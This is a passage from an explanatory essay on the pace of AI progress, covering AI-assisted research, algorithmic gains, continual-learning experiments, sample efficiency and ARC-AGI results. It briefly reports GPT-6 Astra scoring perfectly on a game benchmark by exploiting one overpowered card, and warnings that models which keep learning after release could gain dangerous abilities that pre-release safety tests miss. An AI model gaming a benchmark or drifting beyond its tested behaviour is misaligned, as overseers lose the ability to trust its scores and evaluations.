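In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. End-to-end acceleration means speeding up the whole research process, including waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. If programming takes a quarter of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project still takes 77.5% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

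On 29 November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI with a larger role, telling the *Financial Times* that its help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks. Quick releases of related models don't necessarily mean faster progress in the underlying technology, and an executive promoting a product has reasons to emphasise the role of AI. But DeepMind's progress may also have sped up too recently for its October assessment to detect.

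Even if Anthropic and Google both measured correctly, their results can differ because Anthropic may have automated more of its work, or because the late effect of reasoning training may explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR believes. If AI assistance were a general method that every developer could adopt at once, Google should soon see a similar change.

### Where algorithmic gains come from

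Reasoning training is only one case, so the years before it can help show whether progress usually depends on a few large innovations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely cited estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from an older network design called the LSTM, gave a factor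 of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Both innovations help more as models get larger. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text until DeepMind's Chinchilla work in 2022 showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together.

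| Comparison of LSTM and transformer | How many times as much computing the LSTM needed |
|---|---|
| Small models, easier target | 7.9 |
| Small models, harder target | 29 |
| At 2017 levels of computing (extrapolated) | 77 |
| At 2023 levels of computing (extrapolated) | 352 |

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer's factor of 352 and the training rule's factor of 3.7 make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally. Two innovations therefore account for most of the gain, but the larger one, the transformer, delivered its share over years. It appeared in 2017, and its advantage kept growing as developers used more training compute. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, which could turn one sudden invention into a fairly smooth trend.

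These figures are extrapolated from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million weights to the leading models of 2023, which had many billions. The original estimate of 22,000 may be about ten times too high, according to other work that Gundlach and colleagues cite. They studied only pretraining, so their results don't directly cover reasoning training. But the pattern resembles what happened after o1, when developers got a quick initial gain and a larger one later as they used more of the method.

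If the best algorithms help most at large scale, small fields with small budgets have gained less from this progress than the 22,000 figure. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at small scale below 100. A burst of spending in such a field could therefore cause a larger jump than the extra computing alone would, because the best algorithms would also become more effective.

### How a new method creates new lagging fields

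Reasoning training sped up progress unevenly. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence from Anthropic similarly involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work.

Progress on WeirdML continued at the old rate after reasoning models arrived, even though a program can score the answers automatically. This suggests that ease of checking isn't enough for a new method to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that the trend didn't change because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which isn't how developers had been training them. The result is tentative, because the benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. If it holds up, most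 of a new method's benefit can fail to carry over to a test, even one that resembles the tasks developers train on.

A new general method can therefore create neglected fields where there were none. Suppose every field had kept up with the best models until June 2024. Over the next two years, the record score on the Epoch index rose by 32.5 points. A field that continued at the old rate of 6 points a year would have gained about 12 points and fallen about 20 behind. If developers then extended reasoning training to that field and closed the gap at once, the jump would equal about three and a half years of progress at the old rate, close to the leap in chess. The field would have fallen this far behind even though everyone in it could use each new model from the day of release.

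The transformer spread across fields with similar delays. Developers of language models adopted it soon after 2017, but the large gains came only in 2023 for weather forecasting and in 2025 for prediction from tabular data.

Reasoning training has spread much faster between companies than to new fields. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and scored higher than o1-mini. Extending the training to a new field takes longer because someone has to supply tasks and a reliable way to grade them. If nobody can build a grader for a field, as may be true of philosophy, models may remain much weaker there than in mathematics, even if developers try hard to close the gap.

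The exhaustion claim would hold after each new method only if developers applied that method to every suitable field almost immediately. They are buying training environments for more and more kinds of office work, which should shorten the delay. But they start with the most valuable fields, and another method could arrive before they reach the rest. Those fields would then fall further behind before they had caught up with the last advance.

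## Experiments on continual learning

Reasoning training made models more capable at release. *Continual learning* would let them make lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. A method that achieves it is therefore a leading candidate for the next general method.

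### Why fixed weights limit a model at work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the problem widely known in June 2025 with *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the results five out of ten, and they did not improve with use. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became useful once it had seen how he rewrote them, but the next session started from nothing. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

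Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist said developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and has its own small tasks. Employers value human workers partly because nobody has to set up special training for each task.

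The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that better use of existing models would solve much of this. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he suggests that Patel could save examples of his edits and give them to the model at the start of each session. The post also quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning to fix the podcasting tools. Greenblatt added that most useful tasks had other bottlenecks, and that in programming, for example, the models of the time mostly failed because they got confused or were poor at acting independently.

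### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on what happens at work, but this tends to damage what it has already learned. When later training causes a severe loss of earlier skills, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. They first described it in small neural networks in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

Training a network on a new skill can damage an old one because different skills share the same weights. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its answer to an old question is *a* + *b*, the right answer is 4, and earlier training has set both weights to 2. Its answer to a new question is just *a*, and the right answer is 5. Training on the new question alone raises *a* to 5, so the network now answers 7 to the old question. Setting *a* = 5 and *b* = −1 would get both right, but training on the new question alone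 doesn't change *b*, because *b* doesn't affect the new answer.

Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of the damage. In this case, training on the old question as well would push *b* down as *a* went up. Developers of large models do this, but they must then repeat some of the old training whenever they add something new. People also forget, though usually gradually. According to Transformer, the brain divides the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

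Developers have three main ways to let a model gain from experience despite this problem. They can store the experience as text and leave the weights unchanged, change a small set of weights during use, or retrain the model at intervals.

### Notes and long context

A model with fixed weights can use a record of its earlier work if the record is in its *context*, the text it can process at one time. It can keep the whole history there or write notes and read them later. The model keeps its old skills because its weights don't change. However, the history eventually outgrows the context, and notes may leave out something important.

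Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much such records help. Their benchmark has six sequences of related problems. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer search queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has found out becomes wrong. The researchers run each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculate

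gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 40% without its history and 55% with it, its gain is 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. This measure separates learning from the ability the system had at the start.

| Model | How it keeps its experience | Average gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
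| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, an evolving playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history worked as well as any method designed specifically for memory. On average, the best system still achieved only a quarter of the theoretically possible gain. It learned a lot about forecasting sales and mapping radio signals, but almost nothing about a codebase, poker opponents or a set of medical studies. Asawa and colleagues also measured how well systems used old knowledge immediately after the environment changed. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing at those points, so it was mostly learning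 each new situation from scratch. Some systems kept relying on early beliefs after feedback had shown those beliefs were wrong.

More recent models use notes better. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. They can keep notes and are told that only the last games count. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no improvement over 30 games. The models tried few kinds of deck and took damage that an experienced player would have avoided. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two. Other leading models gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In late July, the gains had been zero or negative.

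This rapid change apparently came from better general models using the same kind of notes as before. Anthropic reported a similar result in June for another card game, Slay the Spire, where stored notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

How a system stores its experience can matter more than a new model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up. Willison reports that it scored 99.9% with an OpenAI set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests.

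### A test based on real jobs

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resemble a job more closely than a board game does. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each, covering 89 jobs from finance to healthcare. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments drew on files, methods and users' preferences from earlier ones. Agents could keep notes and reusable procedures, but their weights stayed fixed.

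The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments. Across 17 systems, the feedback and second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

These totals don't show how much the agents learned. An agent that passed 75% of the assignments it reached, without ever improving, would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of the sequences, almost exactly matching the best agent. But if later assignments are harder, a steady 75% would be a sign of learning. The exam allows an agent to start partway through a sequence, so researchers could test for learning by starting some agents at the fourth assignment without any history and comparing them with agents that had worked through the first three.

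### Updates to a small set of weights

Notes work better for facts and rules than for skills that are hard to put into words. Another approach is to change a small part of the network and leave the rest alone. In the example above, suppose the new question also uses a third weight, *c*, which the old question does not. Training could then get the new answer right by raising *c* from 0 to 3 and leaving *a* at 2, so the old answer would still be 4.

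*Sparse memory finetuning* applies this idea to language models. Researchers add layers with a large table of memory entries, and the network reads only some of them for each piece of text. When training on new material, they update only the entries that the network uses most heavily for that material. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), the method learned new facts at least as well as ordinary training, while performance on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics fell much less. It also outperformed LoRA, the usual lightweight method, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

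A later test was less favourable. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice medical exam questions. Sparse memory finetuning raised its score by 2.5 percentage points. To check for forgetting, they also measured its accuracy on trivia questions and how well it predicted ordinary text, and both stayed within about one point of the original. LoRA and full finetuning raised the medical score more but clearly damaged the other two abilities.

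So the method protected old skills partly by learning less. An employer would want a model that keeps its old skills and also learns new ones, and gaining 2.5 points on an exam is far from learning a medical job. The model also had only about half a billion weights. There is some evidence that larger models forget more, so the result may not carry over to the leading models.

Google has tried building fast and slow learning into the network. Its Titans design adds a small memory module whose weights change whenever something unexpected happens, and its Nested Learning work uses layers that update at different speeds. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a bit less. Google's tests measured how well the model remembered things, not whether it could learn new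 skills in real settings.

### A model that edited its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its own graded answers on mathematics problems. In each session, the model could write code to change its weights and run the altered version on practice problems. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out every change itself.

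The model's main fault was that it often failed to stop. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, about 80% of its answers ran out of space, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in many of the network's layers. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8% because the model finished more answers.

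The model did improve, but by correcting one fault that affected many answers rather than by learning new mathematics, and it had hundreds of graded examples to show what was wrong. A new employee has to learn thousands of details about customers, colleagues and procedures, which no single setting contains, and often hears that work was poor without hearing why.

The improvements also did not accumulate. Each of the first eight sessions started from the original weights. The model withdrew its edit in five of them, and each of the other three edits replaced the one before. A worker who learns continually would keep earlier lessons while learning new ones. The test problems also came from the same collection as the practice problems, so the 6.6 points don't show whether the edit weakened other skills.

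In a second task, the model repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten part of one layer with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of 200 problems and the repaired one solved 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The repair used only mathematics problems, but accuracy on six image tests also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%. So an edit found in one field can help in other fields affected by the same fault.

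Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. A version with 9 billion weights cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This suggests that self-editing could improve as models do, although the evidence comes from only four sizes of one model. For now, the experiment is better evidence that a careful user can fix faults in released models than that a model can learn a job. Each session that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

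### Retraining on experience from deployment

The third approach is to collect data from agents' work and use it to train the model further. Developers already train new versions every few months. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, expects the interval to shrink. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which he co-wrote, a developer adds a training run every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Users would see this as a series of small updates.

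Google Research's *The sleep framework* (2026) proposes a related method in which a model alternates between use and a "sleep" phase, when it absorbs new facts into its long-term knowledge with safeguards against catastrophic forgetting. The proposal shows that Google still considered continual learning unsolved in late October 2026, when it described deployed models as largely static.

There is less public evidence for this approach than for the other two. A small experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows the basic difficulty. Full retraining taught their model more than sparse updates did, but also made it forget more. Mixing in old data should reduce the forgetting. Real work also lacks the set questions and answers of an exam, so somebody has to decide which outcomes were good and which actions caused them. Liu points out that current methods still depend on people to prepare the data.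 An agent that learned like a person would have to work out for itself what to learn from its experience.

Privacy is another limit, because the most useful experience often belongs to customers. In June 2026 Anthropic began storing business customers' traffic with its strongest models for 30 days. It did this for safety purposes and promised not to train new models on the traffic. Under such terms, a company's agents could learn from that company's work, but the lessons could not go into the model everyone else uses.

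### Patel's argument about pooled learning

In June 2025 Patel argued that continual learning would make AI far more powerful even if no other method improved. Copies of a model could do every kind of job at once and combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning all the jobs. He thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence.

The speed comes from working in parallel. A thousand copies that each work for a week together collect about 19 years of experience. If the lessons can be merged, every copy starts the next week with all of them.

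A single discovery can cause a jump throughout a field if people or programs can write it down and pass it on. Ou and Yen (2026) report in *EBR-bench update* that when GPT-6 Astra first played Earthborne Rangers, it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, and Epoch AI has since banned it. One sentence about the card would probably have given other copies of GPT-6 Astra much of the same advantage.

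By December, Patel himself had given reasons to expect less from pooling. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a lot, but the next thousand would mostly repeat their experience. He suspected that the benefit would follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in experience brings a similar proportional gain. If, for example, ten times as many copies made a fifth fewer mistakes, going from a thousand copies to a million would cut mistakes by only about half.

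He argues that continual learning is important because most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. This creates a further difficulty, because such knowledge is of little use elsewhere, so pooling it across companies would not help much. The copies could still share general lessons, such as how to find out quickly what a new employer wants, and a large company could pool what its own agents learn. How powerful pooled learning would be depends mainly on how much of a job's knowledge is general enough to share.

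### The dispute over suddenness

Even in June, Patel expected plenty of warning before any company announced a complete solution. Companies have an incentive to release advances quickly, so he thought "a broken early version" would come first. In December he compared the problem to learning from context, which GPT-3 had demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. He expected an early form of continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away. He also expected rivals to figure out how the first version worked and copy it, as they did with reasoning training.

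Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought a sudden solution was more likely. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that this kind of limitation lasts until someone discovers "a magic trick" that removes it, and gave reinforcement learning on chains of thought as an example. The comparison is good but only partly supports him, because progress after the first jump from reasoning models was mostly gradual.

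Greenblatt thinks the gap is one of degree, which would mean that models aren't missing any single technique. In his view, people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both.

Kokotajlo instead expected fast progress because he thought that AI would soon automate much of AI research, and that this automated research would solve continual learning years earlier than people could. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by the end of 2028 models would learn on the job as people do. Patel gave the same odds for 2032. He finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken that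 objection, because models that do not learn on the job have since settled questions that experts had worked on for even longer. But testing a new learning method requires expensive experiments, whereas a computer can check a proof.

Some people at the laboratories have been more optimistic than Patel. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has long experience of the problem but also a commercial interest in it, because he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

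So far, the evidence supports a modest version of the optimists' view. Models have become noticeably better at learning through notes, without the complete redesign some critics thought necessary. Douglas's prediction looks too strong, since Google still called deployed models largely static in October, and the published methods for updating weights either taught models little or were tested only narrowly. Developers also keep buying training environments for individual industries. Patel infers that they don't expect models to learn such work for themselves soon, though teaching common software once is also more efficient than having every copy learn it separately.

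### What kind of jump a solution would cause

Under the exhaustion claim, continual learning could still cause a jump because it is a new general method, but the effect would vary greatly between fields. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 90% of the general knowledge two jobs require but only 20% of the local knowledge, such as a client's history or the quirks of one factory. Continual learning raises the local figure to 80%.

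| Job | Share of the work that depends on local knowledge | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 5% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| Managing one company's accounts | 60% | 48% | 84% |

The mathematician's assistant would barely change, while the accountant's would go from unreliable to useful. Most benchmarks would not show the difference, because they test public knowledge and start every model afresh. An index built from them could rise smoothly while AI became much more useful in ordinary offices.

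Even if a method for continual learning were discovered suddenly, the gains at work might be gradual. Each copy of the model would still need experience of its particular job, and some lessons come only once a quarter or once a year. The time needed would depend partly on how much the model learned from each example. Pooling experience across copies could help them learn general lessons sooner, but not facts about one employer. The most abrupt gains would probably come where feedback is rapid and many copies do similar work, such as in a large company's customer service.

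Those gains would also come after the developer finished testing. Epoch AI warns that a model able to learn unfamiliar tasks could acquire dangerous abilities that nobody had found before its release. The computer scientist Yejin Choi says more generally that a model's earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once it has changed.

Continual learning would change how fields become neglected. If models learned through use, people in a lagging field could close the gap by giving the models work and correcting the results, and specialist training would matter less. But a field with few users would provide little experience. Models might improve every day at accounting and customer service while learning almost nothing about restoring church organs. AI performance in such a field could later jump when someone put enough copies of a model to work in it, with a learning method that other fields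 had used for years.

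## Experiments on sample efficiency

A model could still learn a lot in a field with few users if it gained enough from each of them. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner gains from each example or trial. The common claim that AI needs thousands of times as much data as a person mixes up three comparisons: how many words it takes to learn a language, how much play it takes to learn a game, and how many examples it takes to grasp a new rule.

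| What there is to learn | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A first language | About 100 million words in childhood | 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model |
| An Atari video game | About two hours of practice for the tester who set the human scores | About two hours for EfficientZero (2021), over 900 for the more economical version of DeepMind's earlier MuZero |
| The rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game | As many actions as the median player who succeeded | About half as many for GPT-6 Astra |

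Qwen3-1.7B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At about three English words for every four tokens, that is roughly 270,000 times as many words as a child hears, though the model also learns law, chemistry and many other languages from that text. The newsletter kaitchup, in *SlimQwen Compression, Elastic Models, and Aurora Optimization*, reports that the company Tilde trained a smaller model on about 100 billion tokens and roughly matched Qwen3-1.7B on two tests of everyday reasoning. Either Tilde's training method saves a great deal of data, or the other 35.9 trillion tokens do little for scores on such tests. Tilde's model still trained on about 750 times as many words as a child hears.

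### What evolution supplied in advance

One objection to all these comparisons is that people do not start from nothing. In the discussion *NanoGPT Slowrun* (sdpmas, 2026), one reader remarked that the human brain had been "learning" for half a billion years before the reader was born.

Evolution can't have passed on many facts, though. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, while 36 trillion tokens of text take up more than 100 terabytes. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning, including expectations about which patterns are likely. The objection helps explain why people learn quickly, but it doesn't show that machines can't. If 750 megabytes of instructions are enough to build a fast learner, engineers may be able to find another set of instructions that also builds one.

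The objection does suggest a fairer comparison. Pretraining happens once and serves every later task, so we can treat it as the model's equivalent of evolution and childhood, and count only the extra data the finished model needs to learn something new. The total amount of data matters to a developer who is running out of text, but a factory with 50 photographs of a rare fault cares only about how much the model needs after release.

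### Training on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well a language model can do when trained on about as many words as a child hears. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set out the rules of its fourth round in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track, and a new track combines English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that entrants compete mainly on tests of grammar. Such a test might check whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet are" than to "the keys to the cabinet is".

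*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, the outcome depends mostly on biases built into the model, such as its design and starting weights. A good result therefore would not show that children learn the way the model does. The point about evolution is similar, since the less data a learner gets, the more its starting point matters.

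Developers of large models have a commercial reason to use data more efficiently. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that high-quality text, not computing power, now limits pretraining.

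The obvious response is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but the gains fade quickly after that. Kim and colleagues tried this with 200 million tokens and found that too many passes made the model worse at predicting unseen text, because it fit the details of its training text too closely. Making the model too big had the same effect.

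They got much further with two old techniques. *Weight decay* pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step of training, so a weight stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, bigger models were always better, and the error followed the equation

loss = 0.05 ÷ *N*^1.02 + 3.43.

Here *N* is the number of weights in billions, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The equation gives a loss of 3.60 for a model with 300 million weights and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion. The loss never falls below 3.43, however large the model is.

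Kim and colleagues got below that limit with an *ensemble*, a set of models trained from different random starting points whose predictions are averaged. This may work because each model picks up different patterns in the same text. They estimate that a very large ensemble of 300-million-weight models would reach 3.34, or 3.27 if each member repeated the text more often with less weight decay. If the members were also larger, ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the ensemble. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

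In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency after a few weeks of work. An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on one billion tokens. If the supply of web text grew 3% a year, it would take about 78 years to grow tenfold.

Q Labs calls ensembling probably the most understudied way of scaling up pretraining. Weight decay and ensembles are decades old, but language-model developers had little reason to push them this far while new text was plentiful. The saving therefore looks like a catch-up jump on a neglected measure in the best-funded field in AI. Even billions of dollars of spending on a task can leave easy gains on a measure that does not yet matter to the industry.

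It is unclear how much of the saving would remain at the scale of the leading models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on repeated text works best when the model updates its weights after smaller batches of examples. Smaller batches make it harder to shorten training by adding processors. The paper extrapolates that training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text could take more than 20 years to get nearly all of the benefit. Training time is not a problem for a specialist field with 200 million tokens of text.

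Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. With their methods, training on 4 billion tokens gave better results than the usual training on the full 73 billion. If this carries over to other subjects, many fields with a modest supply of good text could benefit from existing methods.

### EfficientZero and practice at Atari games

One standard test of reinforcement learning limits a program to 100,000 moves in each Atari game, or about two hours of play. In 2021 EfficientZero scored slightly better on the median game than a human tester with about the same amount of practice. Its average score was 2.7 times the previous best.

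EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns to predict how a game will unfold and uses the predictions to look ahead. MuZero learns from only a few numbers per move, such as the points won. EfficientZero also learns by comparing its prediction of the game's next state with a description of the screen that follows. That description contains at least a few hundred numbers, so each move gives EfficientZero much more to learn from.

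Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) argued about what the result meant. Yudkowsky thought the ratio of scores was nearly meaningless and asked how many more frames of play the older method would have needed to reach the same level. This is hard to tell because even the more sample-efficient version of MuZero, which reused records of past play, had trained on 200 million frames and reached a higher level than EfficientZero, which trained on about 500 times fewer. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that this version of MuZero would need about four times as much play as EfficientZero to match it.

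Yudkowsky thought a big jump here would count against Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero. Christiano replied that DeepMind had not designed MuZero for such short practice, and that it wasn't the best program on this test. A small academic group held the record with a program that was better at predicting the game but did not look ahead. Just combining the two existing methods would have beaten the record by a wide margin. Beth Barnes, who also took part, called EfficientZero's main change "super obvious" and said people had been discussing it in about 2018.

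Christiano roughly estimated that the amount of practice programs needed fell by a factor of four in one year and two in the next, before EfficientZero cut it by another factor of four. At the average rate of those first two years, a fourfold saving would take 16 months. EfficientZero's took about 12, which put it about four months ahead of that rate. Christiano suspected that the true saving was larger, but even a tenfold saving would have put it just over a year ahead, because the field was already moving fast.

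Yudkowsky's more serious point was that the last steps to very powerful AI might also come from an area where few people are working. Christiano agreed that his own view depends on this not happening. Far more people worked on language models than on Atari with limited play, but he expected the research leading to very powerful AI to be much more crowded than even language models were in 2021. He also said he would be truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in robotics.

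Since then, general language models have learned to play unfamiliar games in far less than two hours. This fits Christiano's expectation that important advances would come from crowded areas. But language models start with what they learned in pretraining, whereas EfficientZero learned each game from scratch.

### New rules in the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test to measure how well a system grasps a rule it has never seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2*, which introduced the second version, explains that the tasks require only notions that people are born with, such as that objects persist. A model has to get these notions from its training, so people have a head start.

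Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of the early results, in which OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December of that year, its reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. At the earlier pace of 1.25 points a year, going from 5% to 75.7% would have taken more than 56 years. Part of this jump is a threshold effect like the one in mathematics, but the main cause was a new general method, reasoning training, so the jump fits the exhaustion claim.

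The second version has harder grids. When ARC Prize (2025), which runs the tests, launched it in March 2025, ordinary language models scored 0%. Weights & Biases (2025) reported that panels of people scored nearly 100% at $17 a task, while leading AI systems either did badly or cost hundreds of dollars a task for modest accuracy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% with an open-source program that runs offline.

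Models can reach moderate scores on ARC-AGI puzzles without pretraining on trillions of tokens. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

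ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by the median person who completed it. To score 100%, a system must finish every level about as efficiently as that person.

That is a demanding standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. Each game was completed by at least two people, but in the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games.

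ARC Prize runs a standard set-up so that it can compare models from different companies. The first two scores below come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the third from the technology news site The Decoder, and the last from Faisal.

| Best model so far | When, in 2026 | Score in the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March | 0.51% |
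| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% |

The rise took about nine months, and no single model accounts for half of it, although ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a noticeable step change. This looks more like very rapid incremental progress than a single jump.

### Gains from better use of the same experience

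Some of the largest improvements on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing how an existing model was run. OpenAI found that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also cut off the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

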